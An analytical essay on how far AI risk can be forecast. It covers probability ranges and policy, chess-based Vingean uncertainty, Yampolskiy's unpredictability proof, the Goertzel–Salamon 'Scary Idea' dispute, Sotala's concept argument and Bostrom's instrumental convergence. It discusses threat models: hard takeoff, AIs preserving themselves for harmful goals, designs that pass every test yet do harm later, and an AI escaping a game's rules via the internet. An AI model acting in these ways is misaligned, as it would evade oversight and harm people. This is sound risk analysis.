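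An agnostic can express her position mathematically as a set of probabilities. She keeps every probability she can't rule out, often all those between two limits, and a wider range reflects less knowledge. She would give exactly 50 per cent for heads on a coin she knows is fair, but might give everything from 20 to 80 per cent for a badly bent coin she has never seen tossed. Saying "50 per cent" for both would hide this difference in knowledge. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that his own reasoning software drew on a related method, which considers an "envelope" of starting distributions.

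Giving a range instead of a single figure still requires evidence, because someone has to justify the limits. A person who can't explain why an estimate should be 10 per cent rather than 12 may find it just as hard to explain why a range should stop at 33 per cent rather than 40.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, apply this kind of doubt to government in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024. They accept that evidence of an extinction risk might come too late, but point out that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions. In their view, estimates of AI extinction risk present speculation as if it were measurement. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and an astronomer can calculate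 the path of an asteroid. There is no record of earlier extinctions caused by AI to estimate from, and the risk depends on what people and institutions do as well as on physics.

They therefore favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They also say that some restrictive policies would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, asked how they can be confident that a policy would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it reliably. The objection isn't decisive, since someone can know that a policy raises a risk without knowing how large the risk is. But showing this requires a separate argument about the policy, not just doubts about forecasting.

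### Can anyone avoid having a probability?

Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in, reply that people's choices reveal a probability even if they never state one. Suppose a ticket pays 100 dollars if an AI system causes a serious accident this year. Someone who buys it for 20 dollars acts as if the probability is at least 20 per cent, and someone who refuses acts as if it is no more than that. Varying the price could narrow the range to a single figure. Likewise, a government that won't pay for a safeguard acts as if the danger is too small to justify the cost.

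The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti argued that people whose prices for bets break the rules of probability expose themselves to guaranteed losses. Suppose you pay 60 dollars for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if there is an accident, and another 60 for one that pays 100 dollars if there is no accident. You have spent 120 dollars and will get back exactly 100.

A defender of ranges can answer both points. Suppose her range is 1 to 33 per cent. She buys the first ticket for 1 dollar or less, sells it for 33 dollars or more, and refuses to trade at prices in between. Her refusal to buy at 20 dollars doesn't show that she puts the probability below 20 per cent, because she won't sell at 20 dollars either. She also avoids de Finetti's trap. If the probability is 10 per cent, say, every trade she accepts is favourable to her on average, so no combination of those trades is guaranteed to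 lose money.

She can still miss a sure profit by refusing. Suppose a dealer offers to sell her the ticket for 10 dollars and, after she refuses, offers to buy the same ticket from her for 20. She may refuse both offers, although accepting both would have earned her 10 dollars for certain. If she knows about both offers beforehand, she can accept them together, but in real life she won't always know about the second offer when she decides on the first.

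Muehlhauser and Goertzel also disagreed about the foundations of probabilistic reasoning. Goertzel said that de Finetti's argument and similar ones assume more computing power than any real mind has. Muehlhauser answered that probability theory is an ideal for finite minds to approximate, and Goertzel replied that no theorem shows that approximating it is the best way for a mind with very limited resources to reason. Even if Goertzel is right, a government can't refuse every bet, because requiring a safety test and not requiring one are both bets.

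### Which decisions a range settles

Alexander asked whether Cowen's "distant possibility" of extinction meant 1 per cent, 5 to 10 per cent or 33 per cent. The arithmetic is easier for a disaster with a dollar cost. Suppose an AI disaster would cost 1,000 billion dollars, and a government knows only that its probability is between 1 and 33 per cent. The government considers three measures separately, comparing the cost of each with the average loss it would prevent.

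| Measure | Cost (billion dollars) | Share of the risk removed | Net benefit at 1% | Net benefit at 33% | Breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of AI accidents | 0.5 | one tenth | +0.5 | +32.5 | 0.5% |
| Safety tests before release | 40 | half | −35 | +125 | 8% |
| A long halt to development | 400 | nine tenths | −391 | −103 | 44% |

The tests prevent an average loss of half of 1,000 billion dollars times the probability. That is 5 billion dollars at 1 per cent and 165 billion at 33 per cent.

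The government can make two of the three decisions without narrowing its range of probabilities. Reporting is worth its cost at every probability in the range, so it is the kind of policy that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The halt isn't worth its cost at any of them. The decision about the tests remains open because their break-even point, 8 per cent, lies inside the range. It would also lie inside a narrower range of 5 to 10 per cent, which Alexander tentatively attributes to the median AI researcher. The government could pay for research into whether the risk is above or below 8 per cent. If it has to decide now, it needs a further rule. Two governments with identical beliefs could choose differently, because one might guard against the worst case and adopt the tests, while the other might demand proof before spending money and reject them.

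The answers also depend on the size of the loss. If the loss were ten times as large, the break-even points would fall to 0.05, 0.8 and 4.4 per cent. The tests would then be worthwhile across the whole range, and the open question would be whether the halt is worthwhile. Cowen's claim that AI is coming anyway affects the third column. If a halt in one country removed none of the risk, it would not be worthwhile at any probability, however large the loss.

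A government that makes no claim about how likely the disaster is has to allow for every probability from 0 to 100 per cent. All three measures would waste money if the probability were zero and be worth their cost if it were 100 per cent. Agnosticism therefore leaves all these decisions open, including whether to halt development or proceed.

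## The stronger chess player

A beginner who plays the world champion can't predict the champion's moves, but he knows he will lose. Yudkowsky has used this example since 2008 to explain how people could forecast what machines more intelligent than themselves will bring about.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* works through the example with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't foresee its moves. They still knew it would try to win, because they had designed how it chose its moves. This state of mind is called "Vingean uncertainty", after Vinge. As a program gets stronger, people become less confident about its next move and more confident about how the game will end.

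### The result without the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than some lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell them apart by their moves. In any given position, he would guess that either man would play the best move Yudkowsky himself could find, so his guess would be the same for both. But he can predict that their game will end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won. A draw or a win for Mr. G would count against his belief.

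Chess federations make such predictions with the Elo system. A player rated D points above her opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half a point. An advantage of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. The last column below assumes that no games are drawn and that no game affects the next.

| Rating advantage | Expected score per game | Chance of failing to win a ten-game match |
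|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 200 | 0.76 | 7% |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.1% |
| 800 | 0.99 | about 1 in 43 million |

Predicting the moves is far harder. A spectator who guessed the stronger player's moves correctly nine times out of ten would have only a 1.5 per cent chance of getting all 40 moves of a game right. At five times out of ten, the chance would be about one in a trillion.

The Elo formula predicts a player's score from the difference in ratings alone, without using the moves. The ratings come from earlier results. Players gain points when they score better than the formula predicts and lose points when they score worse. The forecast therefore depends on past games in which people were almost always trying to win.

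Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, and would predict the same if the friend lived in another part of town. To predict this, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city.

### A player who moves at random

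A program that picks legal moves at random is also hard to predict. If each position has 30 legal moves, nobody can guess its next move more than one time in 30 on average. But it plays terribly. Suppose that five times in a game, only one of the 30 moves avoids a decisive loss. The program will find all five saving moves in about one of every 24 million games.

Two chess players can both be unpredictable while one is almost certain to win and the other almost certain to lose. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (October 2008), Yudkowsky described the unpredictability of intelligence as "not at all like noise or randomness". A spectator who can't predict an AI's actions has no reason to conclude that it acts at random.

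Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each move, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. If there are 20 legal moves, you could give each one 5 per cent. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to lose.

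Suppose that ten times in a game, a novice sees two moves that look equally good to him, and only one of them wins. He gives each a 50 per cent chance of being the winning move. RandomBlue will find all ten winning moves in one game in 1,024, while Deep Blue, if it is strong enough to see which move wins, will find them every time. The novice can foresee this difference without knowing any of the winning moves, because only Deep Blue's choice depends on which move wins. If he could calculate every line of play to the end, he would know which moves win and would no longer give them 50 per cent.

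A surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a bad move that came up by chance, so you expect to win sooner, whereas one from Deep Blue probably means that you misjudged the position, so you expect to lose sooner. A page from the Future of Life Institute applies the same reasoning to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, some of whose moves looked like mistakes to human professionals. AlphaGo doesn't play perfectly, but people can't reliably spot its errors. Suppose a professional misjudges one position in five and the program one in a hundred, independently of each other. When only one of them is right, it is the program about 96 per cent of the time.

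### Pinballs, coins and thermostats

Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* doubted that this combination of unpredictable steps and a predictable result had much to do with intelligence. One pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, but everyone knows that gravity, which isn't intelligent, will bring it to the hole at the bottom. Another reader, commenting on a later repost, *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, made a similar point about fair coins. Nobody can predict a single toss, but in 10,000 tosses the share of heads will fall between 49 and 51 per cent about 95 per cent of the time.

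These objections succeed against anyone who treats the combination as a sign of intelligence. They don't weaken the chess forecast, which depends on knowing that Kasparov is trying to win. Someone who knows the odds at every bumper can work out where the pinball will end up, as another reader replied, but the novice can't work out who will win from his odds for every chess move alone. The pinball doesn't change course if someone moves the hole, whereas a driver who meets a closed road looks for another way to the airport.

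A reader who knew control theory gave an example closer to Yudkowsky's. If he sets a thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but he can't say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The thermostat does whatever corrects the temperature at that moment. He found nothing mysterious in this, or in Kasparov's victories. People don't know how Kasparov wins, but they know from his record that he can. On this account, the forecast requires a system that reliably corrects itself towards a known result, and such a system can be very simple.

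### Yampolskiy's impossibility proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns the Deep Blue argument into a general four-step proof that superintelligent systems are unpredictable. He defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals.

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
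2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Making the same decisions makes the person as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition must be false.

The proof only works if we suppose that a person can predict all of the superintelligence's decisions. Someone who could predict only some of them could match it on those and do worse on the rest, without contradiction. The proof therefore shows only that people will mispredict at least one decision. Correctly predicting 999 decisions out of 1,000 would be consistent with it. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance, but he thinks there is a general limit on its accuracy.

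The second step requires the prediction to arrive in time. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* observed that a person could carry out Deep Blue's calculations by hand and so predict its moves exactly. If a program examines 100 million positions a second for three minutes, a person who needs one second per position would take about 570 years to predict its move. Whether that person plays chess as well as the program depends, as the reader said, on whether speed is part of intelligence.

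A second computer removes the delay. Someone who runs an exact copy of a chess program, with the same inputs and the same random numbers, can predict every move before the original makes it. He can also play as well as the program by copying those moves, without becoming a better chess player. The third step then fails unless "the person" includes the computer. Arbital avoids the problem by limiting the principle to prediction "without machine aid", and Yampolskiy could limit his proof in the same way. It would then apply only to unaided people, but the engineers who build AI systems have computers and often copies of the system. However, they have to give a copy the situation the original will face, which they may not know, and running a copy of a dangerous system may itself be dangerous.

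The third step also fails for single decisions when there is only one good option. If the world champion is in check and has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it with certainty. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), an ordinary adult can learn perfect play, so no opponent can be better. Arbital restricts the principle to fields too complicated for perfect play. Yampolskiy's proof needs a similar restriction, although he says that unpredictability is most pronounced in unfamiliar fields.

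With these restrictions, the proof shows that unaided people can't predict every action of a system that is better than they are at a complicated task, which is roughly what chess players already knew about Deep Blue.

Yampolskiy also suggests estimating the amount of surprise from the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system. The random chess player is a counterexample, because it is less intelligent than a grandmaster but more surprising. One common measure adds one bit of surprise each time the probability of an event halves. A grandmaster's move that a spectator thought 50 per cent likely carries one bit, and each of the random player's 30 equally likely moves carries nearly five.

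### Outcomes, rates and limits

The proof doesn't rule out predicting outcomes, and Yampolskiy says so. Deep Blue's developers, he notes, could predict that it would try to win. He also quotes Bostrom, who expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and who thought its creators' values might determine what the world looks like afterwards. Bostrom's forecasts are bold, and the second assumes that the creators can give the machine their values, but the proof doesn't rule out either one.

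People can also predict how often players will choose particular moves. The chess model in *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017), built by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, gives every possible move a probability, using the values that strong chess programs assign to the moves and numbers that describe the player's skill. An expanded version fitted the data 5 to 50 times more sharply, but gave a probability near zero to some moves that people had played. So a forecast can improve overall while getting worse for particular actions. Regan's model also relies on programs stronger than the players it describes, and people trying to predict a superintelligence might not have a stronger system to use.

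Even the strongest player has limits. Claude Shannon pointed out in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that, with perfect play on both sides, every chess position is either a win for one side or a draw. No program can win from a lost position against perfect play. Yampolskiy quotes an example from chemistry, where the known rules suggest that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent couldn't turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals.

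Such limits are only as reliable as our knowledge of the situation. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent uncontainable when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or predict sharply what it can and can't do. A strong chess program's play is uncontainable to a novice, but the novice knows the program won't knock the board over. Likewise, the noughts-and-crosses machine can't beat a competent human unless it acts outside the rules of the game, for example by finding a way to turn its transistors into a radio, reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

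In the strong form of uncontainability, people couldn't recognise a strategy as a good one even if they saw it in advance. Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. She would understand running cold river water over the walls, but she wouldn't understand the air conditioner because she doesn't know the physics that makes it work. If she trusted the designer, she could still predict that the house would get cooler, though not the noise or the electricity bill.

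Yampolskiy raises a related worry about side effects. He says there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that the great majority are unsafe. This is another claim about "most" members of an infinite set with no way to weigh them, and a system doesn't choose its path at random. But the worry is reasonable, because Yudkowsky's passenger can know he will reach the airport without knowing whether his friend will run red lights on the way.

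Nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program, but its programmers can prove that it never makes an illegal one, because a guarantee can cover a whole set of actions without specifying which one will occur. Yampolskiy's proof therefore doesn't establish his conclusion that unpredictability will always make 100 per cent safe AI impossible. He would also have to show that no such guarantee could cover everything that matters outside a game.

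### Unpredictability without superior intelligence

A simple program can make any forecaster wrong if he has to give it his forecast first. If he says it will print "yes", it prints "no", and vice versa. He would be wrong every time, even if he knew every line of its code and were far more intelligent than anything else in the world. He can get it right if he keeps his forecast from the program.

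The philosopher Amanda Askell considers a more general limit in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019). If an agent is free to choose, others may sometimes be unable to predict its choice even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if it doesn't choose at random. This limit would apply to predicting equals as well as superiors.

In *Pessimism about AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that people may never be able to show that a highly intelligent AI is safe. They assume that no intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. If a relatively simple procedure could predict whether an AI's actions would lead to harm, a sufficiently intelligent AI could run it on itself and learn the result of its own deliberation in advance. That contradicts the assumption, so they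 conclude that no such procedure can exist.

They admit that they have no argument from first principles for the assumption, only its intuitive appeal. They also accept that an outside observer might predict a decision from detailed knowledge of a brain, though this would take much more computing than the deliberation itself. So engineers with larger computers than the AI might succeed where the AI fails. The assumption rules out only certainty. A man can be almost sure that he won't sell his house tomorrow, even though he hasn't weighed the reasons, and engineers might settle for being almost sure too.

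### A grandmaster who may want to lose

Everyone at a chess tournament knows that the players want to win. Suppose instead that a spectator thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the stronger player has taken a bribe to lose. If she is honest and 800 points stronger, her expected score is 0.99. If she took the bribe, it is zero, since she can always resign. The spectator's forecast is therefore 0.6 × 0.99, or about 0.59. If she were only 400 points stronger, the forecast would be 0.55. No increase in her strength could raise it above 0.60, but with the same 800-point advantage it would rise to 0.89 if the spectator became 90 per cent sure that she was honest.

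Likewise, a competent AI will probably get what it is aiming for, even if we don't know what that is. Arbital notes that people who found a well-made alien machine full of pipes and superconducting cables could tell that it moved energy efficiently, because that is useful for many purposes. They could recognise intelligent design without knowing what the machine was for, but they couldn't tell whether they would welcome the result.

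Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the chess argument fails as a reason for confidence about AI. The argument is that people don't need to predict AlphaGo's next move because they know it will bring the program closer to winning. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that safety doesn't require predicting every action. But they argue that knowing a system's goal already requires predicting what it will do, and they defend this claim for three accounts of what a goal is.

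A goal may be a summary of behaviour, so that rabbits want carrots in the sense that they tend to eat them. In that case, nobody can know that an AI doesn't want to hurt people without already knowing that it tends not to. A goal may also be something a system learns in training. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that has learned to find a red square in a maze. When its makers release it and give it access to red paint, it starts painting the ground red, because it had learned to like red ground. Finally, a goal may be something engineers write directly into the system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that this would solve the problem, but call it a technological fantasy for the kind of AI that companies train today.

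Their objection shows that "we know its goal" is itself a forecast that needs its own evidence, but it doesn't rule out having that evidence. Yudkowsky's passenger infers what his friend wants from what his friend has said and done, and Arbital describes inferring an agent's goal from the results of its past actions in much the same way. The inference is weakest when the system enters a situation unlike any in its record. Suppose the robot has found the red square in all of 1,000 mazes. By a standard statistical rule, its makers can be about 95 per cent confident that it will fail in fewer than three of every 1,000 similar mazes. They can't use the rule to estimate what it will do with a can of red paint, because none of the mazes contained one.

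## Goertzel's objection that nobody is building a random mind

In 2010 Ben Goertzel and his father taught a class on the Singularity at Rutgers University. One of their guest lecturers was Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, the research group that Luke Muehlhauser later ran. In his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel recalled Salamon telling the students that a superhuman AI was almost sure to destroy humanity unless its makers based it on an explicit theory of "Friendliness", the institute's word for being reliably good for humans. When he asked her why, she answered that a mind picked at random from mind space would have practically no chance of being friendly.

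Goertzel told Salamon this was irrelevant, because "nobody is advocating building a random mind". He and others wanted to build a mind with a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like design, but more rational than people in choosing actions to serve its goals. They would then raise it in a caring way and make it part of society. He said Salamon then made a weaker claim, that the risk wasn't zero and that with so much at stake it was better to be safe than sorry.

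This is only Goertzel's account, and he was paraphrasing from memory, although he said a recording of the session was online. He also said he had had much the same argument with Yudkowsky and four other people connected with the institute.

If Goertzel is right, Salamon used a fact about one way of picking minds to predict the result of a quite different one, so the prediction doesn't follow. But his objection doesn't show how likely his own method is to produce a friendly mind, and a goal system that looks friendly may not be.

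### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel had written about the institute's position at greater length in a blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). He had for a while held the title of Director of Research at the institute, which had also helped fund OpenCog, his open-source AI project. He wrote the post after readers who shared the institute's views told him that his work would kill everyone if it succeeded. One of them compared going ahead without complete certainty of safety to committing the Holocaust.

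The Scary Idea is that anyone who builds an advanced AI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably bring the human race to an end. Goertzel couldn't find a clear written argument for it, so he put one together from what people at the institute had told him or posted online:

1. A mind pulled at random from the space of all possible minds is very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
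2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might quickly change into one with little respect for them.
3. An AI that reaches a certain level of intelligence is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that people can't stop it, which the institute called a "hard takeoff".
4. A hard takeoff is highly likely to end badly unless the AI started from a provably friendly design.

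Goertzel found the claim about random minds "reasonably plausible", but he wasn't convinced, because great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. He agreed much less with the rest. He thought human values were fairly robust because they have changed through history and take many forms. He considered a hard takeoff very unlikely before an AI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He had no strong view on how a hard takeoff would turn out if the AI seemed friendly but nobody had proved that it was.

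In this longer argument, nobody builds a random mind either. The builders choose the initial mind, and the hard takeoff then turns it into one "drawn from the vast majority of mind-architectures" that don't suit humans. Goertzel's answer to Salamon therefore doesn't refute the argument he had reconstructed himself. For that he needed his other objections, about takeoffs and the robustness of values. But the institute's side also needed a reason to think that self-improvement would scramble an AI's goals. Häggström's paperclip maker, for example, would avoid any upgrade that made it care less about paperclips.

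In *Ben Goertzel* (2010), a LessWrong thread about the post, some readers argued over whether mind design space contains every combination of intelligence and empathy. One commenter accepted that it does, but added that some of the weird points in it are "weighted much less heavily". This distinguishes the set of possible minds from a probability distribution over them, although the commenter didn't say where the weights came from.

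In the 2012 dialogue, Goertzel asked the institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser sympathised, provided that Goertzel was remembering the conversations correctly. He said publicly that the idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to try to formalise the arguments and then write them up for whatever he still believed.

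Muehlhauser was conceding a gap in the literature, which doesn't make the idea false. One reader of the dialogue thought the argument was already simple enough. In this reader's view, a hard takeoff gives an AI enormous power, its goals become fixed along the way, and the results are horrible unless those goals include everything humans value. The reader saw little chance that an AI would arrive at human values by itself. This version doesn't rely on a random draw, but its last step is a claim about what goals a learning system would develop, which needs evidence about such systems.

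Another reader suggested that people on LessWrong tended to think of every advanced AI as essentially a computer program, while Goertzel thought of some as partly like persons. If so, each side expected future AIs to come mostly from a different part of the space of possible minds, and neither had shown that its expectation was right.

Goertzel repeated his complaint in *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book of the same name. He granted that the arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky had some logical foundation. But he thought people often discussed arguments that a terrible outcome was possible as if they showed it was likely.

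### How a builder's purpose changes the odds

Suppose there is a finite collection of designs for a mind, and one in a billion has a property that people want, such as caring about human welfare. If every design is equally likely, the chance of getting one with the property is one in a billion. If builders work in a way that makes each design with the property k times as likely as each design without it, the chance becomes k/(k + 999,999,999), because there are 999,999,999 designs without the property for every one that has it.

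| How strongly the process favours each wanted design (k) | Chance of getting a wanted design |
|---|---|
| 1 (no preference) | one in a billion |
| 1,000 | about one in a million |
| 1 million | about 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 50% |
| 100 billion | 99% |

Goertzel was surely right that people who are trying to build a friendly mind will do better than chance, which means k is greater than 1. Salamon's conclusion could still be right. If one possible mind in a billion is friendly, builders who do a million times better than chance still fail 999 times out of 1,000. Estimating their chance of success requires both the share of friendly minds in the space and k, and k has to be estimated from knowledge of how the builders work.

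A factor of a billion can come from only thirty yes-or-no decisions, which define 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, designs. Suppose people want exactly one of these designs, and the builder's mistakes on different decisions are independent.

| Chance of getting each decision right | All 30 right | No more than one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (tossing a coin) | one in 1.07 billion | about one in 35 million |
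| 90% | 4% | 18% |
| 95% | 21% | 55% |
| 99% | 74% | 96% |

A careful builder does vastly better than someone who makes each decision by coin flip. If she has a 99 per cent chance of getting each decision right, most of her failed designs will contain a single mistake, whereas a typical random design contains about 15.

How much such near misses matter depends on whether human values are fragile. The right-hand column gives the chance of success if an AI with one mistake in its values is still good for people, as Goertzel's view of values would suggest, and the middle column gives it if a single mistake ruins everything. A builder who gets each decision right 95 per cent of the time would probably succeed in the first case and fail in the second. The builder's figures hold only if she knows what she is aiming for. If she misunderstands what people want, she will make the same mistake every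 time, however carefully she works.

### When usefulness and testing don't help

Companies build AI systems they can sell, so the next advanced AI will almost certainly be commercially useful. This excludes nearly all possible minds, including all those that do nothing, but it may not make the next AI any more likely to be friendly.

Suppose there are a million billion possible designs, a million of them wanted, and that one in ten thousand is commercially useful, among wanted and unwanted designs alike. Companies that insist on usefulness rule out 99.99 per cent of the space, which leaves 100 billion designs, 100 of them wanted. The result is nothing like a random pick from the whole space, but the chance of getting a wanted design is still one in a billion.

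Selecting for usefulness changes the share of wanted designs only if they are more or less likely to be useful than the others. Customers avoid products that cheat or insult them. If this made wanted designs a thousand times as likely to be useful, their share would rise from one in a billion to one in a million. But an AI that refuses profitable, harmful work might sell less well than one that agrees to do it. If wanted designs were half as likely to be useful as the others, their share would fall to one in two billion. The market favours good qualities that buyers can see and will pay for, but it may not favour others.

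Testing has a similar limit. Suppose engineers have built an AI that, as far as they know, is equally likely to have any of 100 designs. One design is what they want, 90 would misbehave during tests, and nine would pass every test but do harm in some situation the tests don't include. If the AI passes every test, the chance that it has the design they want rises from 1 to 10 per cent. More tests of the same kind wouldn't raise it further, because all ten remaining designs would pass them.

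The engineers need tests that distinguish between the remaining designs. Suppose the wanted design always passes a new test, and each of the nine harmful designs fails it half the time. A pass raises the odds that the AI has the wanted design from 1:9 to 1:4.5, or about 18 per cent. If the AI passes five such independent tests, the odds rise to 32:9, or 78 per cent.

The figure of 10 per cent also depends on the engineers' methods being equally likely to produce each of the ten designs that pass. The figure would be higher if their learning method favoured the wanted design over its look-alikes, and lower if it favoured the look-alikes. A learning method's tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well is called its inductive bias. Researchers can't detect this bias by counting passes, but they can study it directly.

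### Sotala's reply

Kaj Sotala, who did paid work for the Singularity Institute, answered Goertzel within weeks of Muehlhauser's concession. In a draft called *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* (Sotala, 2012), Sotala called Goertzel's complaint valid and left random minds out of his own argument. He argued that even the AI Goertzel wanted to build, with friendly-looking goals, a human-like design and a caring upbringing, had a very large chance of being unfriendly.

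Sotala argued that at some point people will no longer control the AI's goals or behaviour, and that what it does will then depend on the concepts that make up its goals. An AI with the goal of making people happy, for example, needs concepts of happiness and of a person. Nobody has fully satisfactory definitions of most everyday concepts, and many different versions of a concept fit the same human behaviour. People share inductive biases that lead them to similar versions, but Sotala thought that an AI without those biases would most likely learn different ones.

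He then argued that a powerful AI might exploit any difference, with catastrophic results. Even an AI that was right about almost everything else might destroy humanity because it had a different concept of time. People couldn't check for such differences safely, because they couldn't read the AI's concepts directly from the machine. They would have to infer them from its behaviour, just as the AI has to infer theirs.

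One commenter asked why an AI with superhuman intelligence wouldn't work out what its makers meant by "make people happy" and do it. He pointed out that Google Maps takes people to the McDonald's they have in mind without understanding anything. Sotala answered that an AI doesn't interpret its programming, because the AI is its programming. Hungry people don't ask what evolution was trying to achieve with hunger, then stop feeling hungry if that purpose doesn't apply. If Sotala discovered that he was a robot built to further some scientist's plans, he wouldn't want to rewrite his values to suit the scientist.

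This answers the commenter's objection, since an AI can understand an intention without sharing it. The answer doesn't apply to an AI whose makers have given it the goal of doing what they mean. Sotala thought giving an AI this goal would be just as hard, because "what we mean" depends on the same slippery concepts.

Sotala's argument is better than the one Goertzel attributed to Salamon because it concerns the process that would produce the AI. Its weakest step is the inference that an AI whose concepts differ from ours would cause a catastrophe. No two people have exactly the same concept of fairness, and most families live with the differences between parents and children. Sotala's argument works only if the AI is so powerful, and pursues its goals so hard, that small differences become disastrous. Another commenter, reading as a theoretical computer scientist, found the draft fuzzy because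 Sotala never defined the kind of AI he was discussing. Without a definition, it is hard to tell whether a given system would pursue its goals that way.

People can check at least the claim about mislearned concepts by examining what learning systems pick up from human examples. There was little to examine in 2012, but language models have since provided a great deal.

### Bostrom's three grounds for prediction

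Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, set out the orthogonality thesis and then asked how anyone could predict what a superintelligence would want. He wrote that a "random intelligent alien" would probably have motives to do with food, temperature, injury, predators and offspring, because it would have evolved. An AI need not care about any of these things, since evolution wouldn't have made it, but Bostrom still thought there were at least three grounds for predicting its motives.

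The most direct way to predict what an AI will do relies on the competence of its designers. If they can give it a goal of their choosing, and that goal stays the same afterwards, a forecaster could say something about the AI before it was built by finding out who was going to build it and what they wanted. Greater intelligence would make the AI better at pursuing the goal. Bostrom warned that the orthogonality thesis doesn't make it easy to give an AI a chosen goal, even for people who know how to build the intelligence.

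He also thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, than one with human-like values. If so, designers could be very good at installing goals that nobody wants but much worse at installing the ones people care about, and k in the calculation above would be large for the wrong property.

A forecaster can also rely on an AI inheriting human motives. Engineers might one day scan a human brain in fine detail and run a copy of it as software, which Bostrom calls whole brain emulation. The copy might have the motives of the person scanned, and might keep some of them after being made superintelligent. The forecast then depends on whose brain was scanned and on whether the motives survive the copying, the running and the enhancement, any of which Bostrom says could easily corrupt them. Goertzel's proposal relies on inheritance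 only loosely, because he would imitate the general plan of a human mind rather than copy a particular one. Language models trained on human writing are another intermediate case.

Finally, a forecaster may be able to predict some of an AI's behaviour while knowing almost nothing about its final goals, because agents with very different goals would often find the same means useful, such as staying in existence. This works only if the AI is intelligent enough to see that these means would help it, and if they really would help, given its goals and circumstances. Unlike the other grounds for prediction, this one doesn't depend on knowing what the builders wanted or what they copied. It is also the least reassuring, because the AI may be protecting itself in order to pursue a goal that is terrible for people.

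Greater intelligence strengthens a forecast based on the designers' goal, if they managed to install it. It also strengthens a forecast based on useful means, because a more intelligent AI is better at finding them. But it may weaken a forecast based on inheritance, because making a copied mind more intelligent could change its motives.

### The comparison with ordinary software

Another commenter on Sotala's draft, a software developer, pointed out that random code almost always crashes at once. Most of the programs that don't crash are simple endless loops, and the rest are loops that do little more than count. By the same reasoning as the argument from random minds, the next version of a spreadsheet program will crash too. Nobody believes this, because programmers write code for a purpose, run it, and fix whatever goes wrong.

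The developer then used an example to show that people's intuitions about a typical mind change completely with the conditions they impose on the set of minds. An AI that can improve itself without destroying itself is already a very unusual program. He suggested that the simplest goals for such an AI might include a broad rule against harming itself, and that a broad enough rule might end up protecting all life. He called this "Greenpeace by default". Someone replied that living things, especially humans, are unpredictable and get in the way, so wiping them out would help with most goals. The developer said that both the Greenpeace idea and the Scary Idea were baseless speculation.

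Software also gives us a reason not to be complacent, because programs that people write with great care still have bugs. If a company releases a program of 100,000 lines with one mistake per thousand lines, the program has 100 bugs, even though its code is far from random. These will tend to be the mistakes that testing never triggered. For example, no number of tests run in March will reveal a fault that appears only on 29 February.

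The comparison therefore supports Goertzel on random minds but gives little reason to expect the first attempt at a friendly AI to work as planned. People put up with bugs because most do little damage, as when a spreadsheet program prints one column crookedly but still works, and because the company can repair the program after releasing it. Neither reason applies to AI if the premises that Goertzel rejected in 2010 are true. If values are fragile, a small fault does great damage, and if there is a hard takeoff, nobody can repair it in time.

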